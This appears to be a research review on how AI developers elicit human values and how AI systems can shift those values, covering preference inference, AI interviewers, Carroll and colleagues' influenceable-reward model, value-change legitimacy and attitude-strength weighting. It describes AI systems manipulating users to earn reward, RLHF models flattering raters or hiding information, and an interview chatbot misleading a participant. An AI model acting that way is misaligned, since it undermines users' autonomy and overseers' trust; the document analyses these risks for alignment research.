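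Suppose an assistant that doesn't know the answer to a medical question could admit this (A), invent an answer (B) or refer the user to a doctor (C). People prefer A to B with probability 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and B to C with probability 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. The odds of preferring A to C are then 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5. If the first probability falls by half a percentage point, to 0.985, its odds fall to about 66 to 1. The odds of preferring A to C then fall to 66/99, or about 0.66, and the predicted probability falls by 10 percentage points, to 0.40.

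This happens because both good options beat the bad one by a huge margin, so the results are very weak evidence of how the two compare with each other. If people had been evenly divided on both original comparisons, the same half-point change would have moved the prediction by only half a point.

Real data could easily contain an error of this size. With 1,000 comparisons, a measured probability of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.003, so a developer couldn't reliably distinguish it from 0.985. A persuader who changed the minds of only 5 people in 1,000 about inventing answers would make the model favour referring users to a doctor, without ever mentioning doctors.

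Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1. By their formula, the prediction changes more than twice as fast as the first probability in only about 7 per cent of possible combinations, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3 per cent. But widely shared values are likely to produce the lopsided comparisons that cause the problem.

The result concerns how lopsided people's choices are, which differs from how strong their attitudes are. Nearly everyone might prefer A to B without caring much or feeling certain. The result also applies only to inferred preferences. A developer who needs to know how A compares with C can avoid the problem by asking people to compare them.

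### Turning conversations into value cards

Comparisons also don't record people's reasons for their choices. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect those reasons with a process that produces what they call a moral graph. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, such as how a parent should deal with a child who won't do homework. A chatbot based on GPT-4, now a very old model, then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

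If someone replied with a rule or slogan, the chatbot asked what good the rule was meant to protect, when they had acted on it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. The purpose was to find out what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The chatbot then wrote a value card, which the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of what they pay attention to. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. If an earlier card seemed to express the same value, the system showed that one instead, so some people ended up with wording from someone else's interview.

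Participants then judged which values were wiser. Here, one value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against something else. To make this easier, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. In one, a person who wanted to inspire discipline realised that curiosity could be a better route to achievement. Participants read three stories and said whether each person had become wiser.

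When a majority agreed, the system added a link from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then picked the leading values for each context. It counts indirect support, so if people judge curiosity wiser than discipline and a third value wiser than curiosity, the third value benefits from both judgements.

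Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their method protects the alignment target from slogans because the interview replaces them with something from the person's own experience, and the votes tend to favour less ideological values. As evidence, they report that people whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented by the values the interview produced as everyone else did. But people can feel well represented by a value that somebody has recently talked them into, so this is weak evidence of resistance to persuasion.

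One published interview shows what the process can leave out. A Christian participant began by saying that abortion is murder. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage people to follow religions she considered false. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which was misleading, since the cards feed into a shared target. When she still refused, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

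Her main claim, that abortion kills someone, did not appear on the card. The card is less ideological than her first message, as Klingefjord and colleagues say, but she may have meant that message as a sincere moral judgement. A process that treats such judgements as slogans will be hard for campaigners to exploit, partly because it excludes some of what participants believe.

The stories raise a similar concern because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing two stories for every pair of values, one for each direction of change, and randomly assigning participants to read one. If most readers of each story said that the person had become wiser, the links would mainly reflect how convincing GPT-4's stories are.

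### The interviewer's influence on the answers

Later research on AI interviewers mostly examines whether they collect useful material. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a human or AI interviewer. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65 per cent more text, and the researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that researchers have usually judged AI interviewers by the answers they obtain and paid less attention to how they behave.

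When researchers do examine how AI interviewers behave, they find lapses. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews by GPT-4 with six by students. Both kinds of interviewer often broke the guidelines, but in different ways. GPT-4 accounted for 67 per cent of the cases in which an interviewer judged an answer, typically with praise such as "Your definition of politics is quite insightful", and the students accounted for 75 per cent of the cases in which an interviewer suggested possible answers. In an earlier case study, *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), a chatbot told a participant, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias", before asking its next question.

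In earlier experiments, computer feedback about students' thoughts made them surer of their attitudes. An interviewer that calls an answer insightful could likewise make a person more certain just before a survey measures that certainty. People may not notice such influence. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, rated their AI interviewer as impartial, but this doesn't show whether the interviewer affected their answers. Rahman and colleagues found that people's value priorities shifted temporarily after conversations with an AI instructed not to advocate any value.

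Some interviewers are meant to change how people think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that guides people through reflection before it learns their preferences, and cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's statements more stable. An interviewer that prompts reflection is useful if reflection helps people discover what they care about. But an answer can also be stable because the interviewer gave someone a memorable way to put it, rather than because they thought carefully. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the problem of the blunt assistant to any system that helps form the preferences it learns from.

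The studies by Guven, Wuttke and their colleagues were too small to detect a modest influence on people's values, and they weren't designed to look for one. A direct test would randomly assign people to interviewers with different hidden leanings, such as towards independence or tradition, and compare the resulting value cards. It would then repeat the questions a month later without an interviewer.

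Fixed questions would give an AI interviewer less freedom to influence people, and they may not lose much information. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then gave each of them 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their choices from the transcripts with 40.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.2 per cent when it knew nothing about the person and 40.7 per cent for guessing the most common answer. Among the 26 people who answered both fixed follow-up questions and ones the AI had tailored to them, predictions were about as accurate with the tailored questions (40.2 per cent) as with the fixed ones (39.4 per cent).

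A second AI model reviewed wrong predictions and, for 85 per cent of them, found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews covered broad psychological themes rather than the dilemmas themselves, which suggests that a general conversation about someone's life is a poor substitute for asking about the decision an AI system will face. Value cards come from questions about a particular situation, so this result doesn't show that they would do as badly.

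### Reading values and their strength from text

Developers might avoid interviews by having a language model read what people have already written. Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month for *AI and My Values* (2026). An AI model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Adding more users wouldn't average out this error, which would make the alignment target more individualistic than the people it represents.

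Participants also saw the model's account of their values, and 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This makes it risky to rely only on people to correct such an account. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people accepted and defended answers they had never given, and some might do the same with a fluent but wrong description of their values.

Measuring the strength of an attitude is a separate task. Simons and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate tweets, and its ratings were consistent but only partly valid. They also checked whether the model was just responding to emotional language. Controlling for positive and negative wording barely changed the results for supportive tweets, so the model was responding to more than that. But it couldn't clearly separate clarity from correctness, the two parts of certainty. Its scores for certainty, importance and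 moral conviction also correlated at more than 0.62, so the researchers didn't try to estimate the separate effect of each. A model that can't distinguish these dimensions may in effect give developers a single strength score, which can mislead them.

Simons and colleagues also simply asked the model whether each tweet's author felt strongly. For tweets that supported the topic, this worked less well than the detailed ratings. For tweets that opposed it, the simple question showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, while the detailed ratings showed one in the wrong direction. A developer using a newer model should therefore test it separately on supporters and opponents, and compare its ratings with what the writers report.

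### A procedure for eliciting values

The steps below combine evidence from this and earlier research, and nobody has tested them together. They are for a developer who wants to know which values people hold, how firmly they hold them, and how much an AI system could change their answers.

Developers should measure participants' values before they talk to any AI about them, using a written questionnaire with fixed wording. It should cover the decisions the system will face as well as general values, and ask people to explain some of their answers in their own words. The explanations matter because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, repeated questions can't reveal that people mean different things by the same word. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, a 20-minute questionnaire costs $4 per person, plus recruitment. This baseline would still miss any influence from AI that people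 had used before the survey. Adults who have never used AI could provide a comparison, though they probably differ from everyone else in other ways, such as age.

The same questionnaire should separately record several aspects of how strongly people hold each value. People could rate how certain they are, how much they care, how far they see the value as a moral matter, and how hard they found the question. For the 19 values in Schwartz's revised scheme, this adds 76 ratings per person, which at eight seconds each would take about ten minutes and cost about $2. To avoid tiring people, developers could give each person a random selection of these questions. The ratings would not identify people who feel certain only because somebody has flattered them or because they have never heard an objection, and answering the questions may itself make attitudes firmer.

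A language model could also rate how strongly people hold their views, based on their written explanations. In the tweet study, this cost less than half a cent per text, so developers could afford to rate every answer and follow up when the text and the questionnaire differ, for example when someone claims to be certain but writes hesitantly. The model's ratings shouldn't replace people's own, because it may mistake enthusiasm for strength, underrate the strength of opponents' views and miss convictions that people don't bother to express.

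The next step is to retest participants. Repeating about a tenth of the questions within the first session, as Keswani and colleagues did, shows how noisy the answers are. Repeating the questionnaire after several weeks shows how much more the answers change over time. If people contradict themselves on 20 per cent of repeated questions within a session and 28 per cent a month later, only the extra 8 points indicate real change. The delay also gives temporary shifts, such as those Rahman and colleagues found, time to fade.

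The main drawback of retesting is that participants drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study, only about a third completed three sessions. At that rate, a developer who wanted three sets of answers from 1,000 people would have to start with about 3,000, and those who stayed might be unusually conscientious. Repeating a values questionnaire may also make people pay more attention to their values, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. Retesting also can't distinguish a value that would withstand an argument from one that nobody has challenged.

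To find out which values withstand AI persuasion, developers need to expose some participants to counterarguments. An AI could argue against one randomly chosen value with each person, while a comparison group talks to it about something neutral. Everyone would answer a values questionnaire before the conversation, straight afterwards and a few months later. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, each group needs about 390 people. Testing all 19 values against one shared comparison group would take about 7,800 people, or roughly $47,000 in payments for half an hour each. Testing whether certainty about a value protects people from persuasion would take at least four times as many people, assuming the effect differs by 0.2 standard deviations between more and less certain people.

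This step also raises an ethical problem because it could weaken values that people are glad to have, so developers would need to get informed consent and end with a conversation that presents the other side. A single conversation would also miss the effects of months of use, of arguments from more capable future models, and of influence from friends who use the same AI.

Finally, the record should preserve the uncertainty that the earlier steps reveal. Suppose a man chooses honesty over kindness in seven of ten repeated cases, says he is unsure, and moves towards kindness after an argument but returns halfway within a month. Recording only "prefers honesty" would discard most of what the developer has learned. The record should include the 70 per cent, his stated doubt and the dates of his answers, and leave open which answer should have authority. It should also include direct comparisons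 between close options, so that they don't have to be inferred from lopsided ones during training.

Such a record takes more storage, is harder for outsiders to audit and requires training methods that don't reduce every answer to one preferred option. It could also make a system too hesitant if developers treat ordinary noise as deep moral doubt.

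## Theories of which preferences to serve when AI can change them

A man whose priorities shift from honesty towards kindness after he talks to an AI, then halfway back within a month, may report them accurately each time. An AI system that serves him could follow what he valued before contact, what he values now, what he will value later or what he would value on reflection, and more data about him won't determine which it should follow. The kidney choices that Keswani and colleagues collected suggest that such conflicts can arise within two weeks.

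Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must disobey one of the two requests. It may also have helped cause the second, because soothing Alice's worries about her health could satisfy her more than nagging her to eat well. She would end up truly content, though her earlier self might be horrified.

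### A model in which values can change

Engineers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge outcomes, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change *θ* as well as the world.

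The best policy may then depend on which reward function is used to score it. In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to the next one and −100 to doing nothing. If the system stops showing them, he returns to normal.

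Suppose the system adds up the score Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 points, while showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Training would favour converting him, although ordinary Bob would hate the result. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 points and leaving him alone totals 20, so training would favour leaving him alone.

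Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence by comparing *θ* with what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Their definition therefore includes side effects, such as a change in taste that the AI was not rewarded for producing.

### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count at each step. The table shows what the system would do to Bob under each rule.

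| Rule | What the AI maximises | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's values at that step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The whole history's score by the person's values at the end | Converts him | Ignores everything the person thought earlier |
| Initial reward | Every step's score by the person's values at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks in the first record |
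| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score by the values the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on AI helping people to improve their values |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person's values develop | Leaves him alone | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score by the person's current values | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Misses long-term harm |
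| Privileged reward | Every step's score by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes no worse than inaction by any values the person could come to hold | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Existing training methods resemble some of the riskier rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over many steps resemble real-time reward because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can score well by flattering them or hiding information.

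People can also change their judgement over time without anyone arguing with them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, when an AI that seeks a relationship with its user is at its most appealing. The researchers found more functional versions that users grew to like over time, which is a reason to wait before asking people what they prefer. But the researchers also found that an AI's personality could change whether people saw it as a tool or a friend, so the AI may have influenced the later answers too.

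An AI that serves a person's initial values gains nothing from changing the scores, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can still change the person. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but has never pursued it. If an assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate the life. An assistant scored by his original ambition scores highest by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he becomes. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

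Making a system plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing people either. A myopic system will show a misleading headline if it is likely to get a click, even if the reader later distrusts the site because of it. A system with a longer horizon would account for that lost trust, but it would also have more to gain from slow persuasion, like Bob's conversion.

The remaining approach is caution. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those policies, it picks one that no other policy beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. An AI tutor might pass if its pupils approved of the lessons both before and after them. In Bob's case, any conspiracy theory fails under his ordinary values, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that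 when no useful action passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

They conclude that all eight rules either invite unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples are tiny and they chose the scores themselves, so the examples prove that each rule can go wrong but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how it changes. Real developers know much less, which makes the choice harder. Still, the researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

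### When persuasion pays

A smaller example shows where attitude strength matters. Suppose a woman likes to work problems out for herself. An assistant that gives her only hints earns 5 points a month, or 10 over two months. It could instead spend the first month arguing that quick answers matter more, which she would find tiresome and score at 2. If the argument works, the assistant gives her quick answers in the second month, which she would score at 9 by her new value and 1 by her old one. If the argument fails, the assistant goes back to hints and earns 5 in the second month.

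Let *p* be the probability that the argument works. If the assistant serves her values as they stand at each moment, trying to persuade her has an expected score of

2 + 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 7 + 4*p*,

which exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than 0.75. If it serves her initial value, the expected score is

2 + *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 7 − 4*p*,

which is never more than 7, so persuasion never pays. Serving her final value could be the most dangerous rule. If she would look back after changing her mind and give the first month 9 as well, persuasion would score 18*p* + 7(1 − *p*), and it would pay whenever *p* exceeded about 0.27.

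With these scores fixed, the strength of her value affects the real-time calculation only through *p*. Suppose she holds independence firmly, so that an argument against it has a 60 per cent chance of working, but holds privacy loosely, so that the chance is 90 per cent. If the scores are the same for both values, arguing against independence loses 0.6 points on average compared with leaving her alone, while arguing against privacy gains 0.6. Training on her scores at each moment would therefore favour arguing against her weak value and leaving her strong one alone.

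That calculation leaves out the 1 point that the changed outcome gets under her old value. If it were −100, persuasion would score just as well. The calculation therefore doesn't protect a weakly defended value, however bad its loss would seem to the person beforehand. The values most at risk could include ones that people rate highly but have never had to defend, as Maio and Olson's work on truisms suggests.

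Strong values might have another defence if people resent attempts to change them. If resentment cut the first month's score from 2 to 0, persuasion couldn't give a higher total over two months than leaving the values alone, even if it was certain to work. But people in Hong Kong liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one, so developers can't count on resentment.

The strength of a value protects it less when a change would last longer. If the change lasts for *n* months after the argument, the assistant gains by persuading when *p* exceeds 3/(4*n*), which is about 0.06 for a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for cases where one action changes a person's values permanently. If the average score afterwards would be higher than the best available without the change, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough. Persuasion gains the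 assistant less if the change fades. If the woman had an even chance each month of returning to her old value for good, *p* would have to exceed 0.375 however long the period, unless the assistant argued with her again.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the judgements of earlier and later selves. In the example, let the new value have weight *w* when scoring the changed second month, and the old value 1 − *w*, so that the month is worth 9*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 8*w*. Even an argument that is certain to work is then worth making only if *w* is above 0.875, so giving the old value a weight of one eighth is enough to prevent persuasion. The safeguard is strong in this example, but its strength depends on the scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it's unclear how anyone should choose the weights.

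All of these sums also assume that a point means the same before and after the change. Perhaps the woman just starts scoring more generously, so that her new 9 equals her old 6. Persuasion would then score at most 8 in her old units and never be worthwhile, but an assistant trained on the raw scores would still receive a 9.

### Legitimate value change

The scores can't show whether a change of values was good. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores match Bob's exactly, so a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the system convert Bob.

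The scores leave out how the change came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect such changes. Developers can therefore fail by building systems that cause illegitimate change or systems that prevent legitimate change. She calls this the value change problem.

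Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happened rather than on whether the new value is better, because the answer to that may differ depending on whether one judges by the old value or the new one. She proposes testing how far the person directed the change themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a stream of videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between. Finley could have stopped watching but never chose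 the direction of the change, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

Measures of attitude strength wouldn't distinguish these cases. Elsa might be more certain about jazz than Daniel, care about it more and defend it more fiercely because the cult was thorough. To apply Ammann's tests, a developer would need to know how the value developed as well as how firmly the person holds it.

The size of a shift wouldn't be enough to decide which preferences to serve either. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people far more than the stealth chatbot did, yet it does better on Ammann's tests because people could see what the chatbot was doing and push back. The Hong Kong chatbot does worse because it hid which way it was pushing, so participants couldn't correct for its influence.

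Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some changes that people might welcome, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. People also sometimes deliberately give up the power to turn back. For example, someone who enters a locked addiction ward can't stop the treatment halfway, and may later be glad of that. A defender of the tests could reply that the patient chose the ward, and so directed the change even though she couldn't reverse it for a while. Upbringing is harder to reconcile with the tests, because children direct very little of it. Ammann describes the account as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education.

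An AI can change people's preferences illegitimately even if the company behind it isn't malicious. Ammann's essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes an assistant that gets better at predicting its user's meals by narrowing his tastes until he always wants a burger and fries. A researcher who replied to the essay doubts that AI will generally make people more predictable, since unpredictable people may sometimes be easier to please, but agrees with the broader worry. Even a benevolent designer has to specify which changes are acceptable, and training can exploit any mistake in that specification.

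### Governing the path of preferences

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, assumes that a heavily used AI will change people's preferences whatever its designers intend. It therefore argues that the aim should be to govern how preferences change over time instead of matching a fixed target. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to general values, and track a person's beliefs separately. They also distinguish what the AI does from how designers present it, since a menu or a default setting can influence people too.

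They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. The system shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by encouraging a parent to work so hard for her family that she never sees them. The person should still endorse the path when looking back. The system shouldn't change preferences too much or too fast, or make the beliefs behind them less factually accurate. And when it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

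The third constraint, bounded influence, is the most relevant to persuasion. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, *π*, with those under a baseline policy, *π*₀:

Δ*ₜ* = *d*(E[*θₜ* | *π*], E[*θₜ* | *π*₀]).

Here *d* measures distance. The gap Δ*ₜ* must stay below a limit at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a total budget. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an AI tutor, a human tutor.

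As written, the formula has the odd consequence of penalising lasting change most, even when the user sought it. If an assistant raises a user's rating of achievement by 0.3 points on a six-point scale, the change uses 0.3 of the budget for each month it lasts, which comes to 3.6 over a year but only 0.3 if it fades after a month. The formula also compares averages, so it could show no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to make someone much more or much less religious.

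The limit at each step caps the distance from the baseline, but it is supposed to control speed. A system could use up the whole permitted distance in a single conversation. To control speed, the formula would have to limit how much the distance changes from one step to the next.

Bounded influence can still rule out some changes that looking back would allow. If Bob were converted to the conspiracy theories, he would endorse his conversion, so the second constraint would allow it. The limit on change could prevent it, and so could the ban on increasing factual error if the theories were false. An argument that security matters more than freedom would be subject only to the limit on change, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from the ban on increasing error.

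Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so they expect it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own framework permits more, but only after someone has chosen the baseline, the distance measure and the limits, and they acknowledge that these choices are partly moral. They also say a baseline without intervention isn't enough when a person's preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence, since preserving that path would protect the harm. Their paper sketches the framework but doesn't test a system built on it.

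### What people would want on reflection

Another answer is to serve an idealised version of a person's values. People can choose badly by their own standards, and an AI that followed those choices to the letter would be of little use. An older LessWrong page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives an example in which Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B goes against his decision but gets him what he wanted.

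Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this idea to humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. According to LessWrong, it would then act on the wishes that converge. Carroll and colleagues compare the proposal with a philosophical tradition of judging things from the viewpoint of an ideal observer. Richard Brandt described this observer as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm.

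One missing fact explains Fred's whole mistake. It is harder to say what the woman who likes solving problems would want on reflection. More information might show her how much time hints take, or how much she learns from them. If she could think faster, working things out would take less effort, which removes part of the question. Somebody has to decide which improvements count, and people with different values would decide differently.

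*On the limits of idealized values* gives a sympathetic account of the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value, but questions whether this view can supply an authoritative standard. The view may be circular, since a person needs values to choose a way of idealising them. It may also lack a single answer, because different reasonable ways of reflecting might lead to different values. The essay also argues that always trying to approximate the self one would become is too passive, because people partly have to create that self.

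AI makes the indeterminacy worse because reflection can be steered too. An assistant that helps someone think about lying could begin with a doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis or with a husband who hides an affair. Both are relevant, and a person who hears one first may understand the other differently. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people's moral judgements diverged widely after they discussed the same dilemmas with differently instructed models. Those models were openly one-sided, so careful reflection should steer people less, but the result shows how much a guide can influence their judgements. If an AI only simulates a person's reflection, the person can't notice the order of the examples.

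Developers could look for convergence by having people reflect with guides who lean in different directions, and trusting a conclusion more if people reach it with every guide. This would catch a bias that only one guide has, but would miss one that they all share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, for example, three companies' models all moved people towards achievement and power. A useful test would therefore also include human guides and people who reflect alone.

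Even if an AI had a correct account of someone's ideal values, it wouldn't know how far it may go in serving them. If Derek's idealised self still wanted to be a poet, an assistant acting on that wish might push the real Derek into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues regard ideal states of mind as unreachable in practice, so the actual person will always have to live with the outcome.

### A baseline frozen before AI contact

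A developer could try to avoid these judgements by surveying people before they had talked to any AI about their values, and building every later system to serve the values recorded. This is the initial-reward rule with a carefully chosen starting point. It breaks the loop with the blunt assistant, because users who come to approve of bluntness can't change the next version's objective. In the worked example, an assistant that seeks higher scores gains nothing by persuading users, however strong their attitudes are, so weak values are as safe from it as strong ones.

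However, freezing the record protects the alignment target better than it protects people. The blunt assistant may still make its users blunter as a side effect, and the frozen record wouldn't show the change. Advertisers, employers and friends have also already influenced people's preferences before they come to AI. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

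The record also goes out of date as the people in it change. As in the Dutch panel, many individuals' records would become inaccurate sooner than the population average, but even the average becomes less representative as the population turns over. If 2 per cent of a country's adults were new each year, about 18 per cent of adults would be missing from the record after ten years. People who grew up with AI could never supply a baseline from before their contact with it.

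The words in the record can also change meaning. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fail to fit situations that the AI itself creates. Before people used AI to write, nobody writing a survey on honesty had reason to ask whether you should tell a friend that a chatbot wrote your letter of condolence. The paper adds that retraining on new preference data doesn't solve the problem, because people express the new data in the old concepts. That seems too strong, because people can explain in their own words what honesty now requires, and a new survey, unlike a frozen one, could record it.

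A deeper objection is that protecting a baseline of human values from manipulation can also protect it from good arguments, which prevents moral learning. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) argues that efforts to train machines ethically concentrate on identifying values and building them in, and neglect the need for mechanisms of moral change. If the baseline came from a time and place where most people approved of teachers hitting pupils, an AI that served it would keep advising schools on that basis and treat every later objection as a departure from the target.

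A frozen baseline can allow some changes, because people can value changing. Daniel, for example, wanted to appreciate jazz before he did. If the woman who likes solving problems had hoped to become less stubborn about it, the changed second month might score 9 points instead of 1 by her old value. Making the argument would then serve her initial value better when its chance of success exceeded 0.75. The baseline still excludes changes that people didn't want beforehand but would have been right to make, which may include many moral improvements.

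Natural shifts reward is meant to solve this by letting the baseline move as people's values would have moved without AI. The reply to Ammann's essay defends it as a way to keep an AI's effects from being arbitrarily bad by the standards people would otherwise have had. The method allows for moral progress that would have happened anyway, but gives no credit for progress that AI makes possible. The baseline is also hard to estimate, because even people who avoid AI talk to friends and read newspapers that AI has influenced.

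Preferences recorded at an earlier date may be more useful as a check on the target than as the target itself. Suppose a company finds that 40 per cent of people approve of blunt advice before they have used any assistant. It then randomly assigns them a blunt or a gentle assistant, and a year later 52 per cent of the first group and 43 per cent of the second approve. The 9-point gap is evidence that the assistants influenced their users. The company could hold off training its next version on the new answers until it found out how the change happened.

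It would still have to decide whether the change was acceptable, and the assistant would already have influenced any users asked at that point. To address part of this question, the original survey could record what people value and also which ways of changing their minds they would accept, such as hearing both sides from an assistant that states its aim, and which they would reject, such as hidden hints. Those answers would become outdated like the rest of the baseline, but the assistant could not have shaped them.

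## Arguments over whether strongly held values should count for more

After deciding when to record people's preferences, developers must decide how much each answer should count. Most current methods ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. According to *MixDPO* (2026), even methods that allow for differing preferences generally treat everyone's as equally strong. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, points out that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback compress people's judgements into a single reward signal that applies to everyone.

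A developer worried about AI persuasion could filter answers by how strongly people hold them, for example by discarding any answer with a certainty below 5 out of 9. Or the developer could weight answers by strength, so that an answer rated 8 counts twice as much as one rated 4.

### The case for counting strength

Supporters of giving strongly held values more weight can argue that these values are harder to capture, guide more of what people do, and matter more to the people who hold them.

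The evidence on capture is patchy. Moral conviction helps people resist practical arguments more than moral ones, and the clearest test of whether strong opinions withstand AI persuasion used GPT-3, a very weak model. Conviction is more helpful against social pressure. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports that this holds even when people have to disagree with a majority in public. But people can resist a majority that simply disagrees without having to answer any arguments, and an AI can supply dozens of them.

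The evidence that convictions guide action is better. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, in which people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote and campaign. This was equally true on the left and the right. In three studies of campus disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants, people with stronger convictions planned to take more action because they felt obliged to, not because they expected to succeed. An alignment target that ignored these convictions would miss much of what people feel obliged to do.

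However, people who act on their convictions already have more influence. Suppose they are three times as likely as others to answer a company's survey. If their answers also count double, each of them has six times the expected influence of someone with a milder view.

The most persuasive argument for giving strongly held values more weight is based on what people stand to lose. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models tested on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, while Model B slightly improves the other two answers, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse comparisons can always find the model people most prefer.

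Five people indicated the strength of their preferences by stating how much they would pay for one answer over another, across more than 25,000 pairs. Stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than making a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Some advantage was expected, since only the first model had learned from amounts of money, but the amounts were evidently not just noise.

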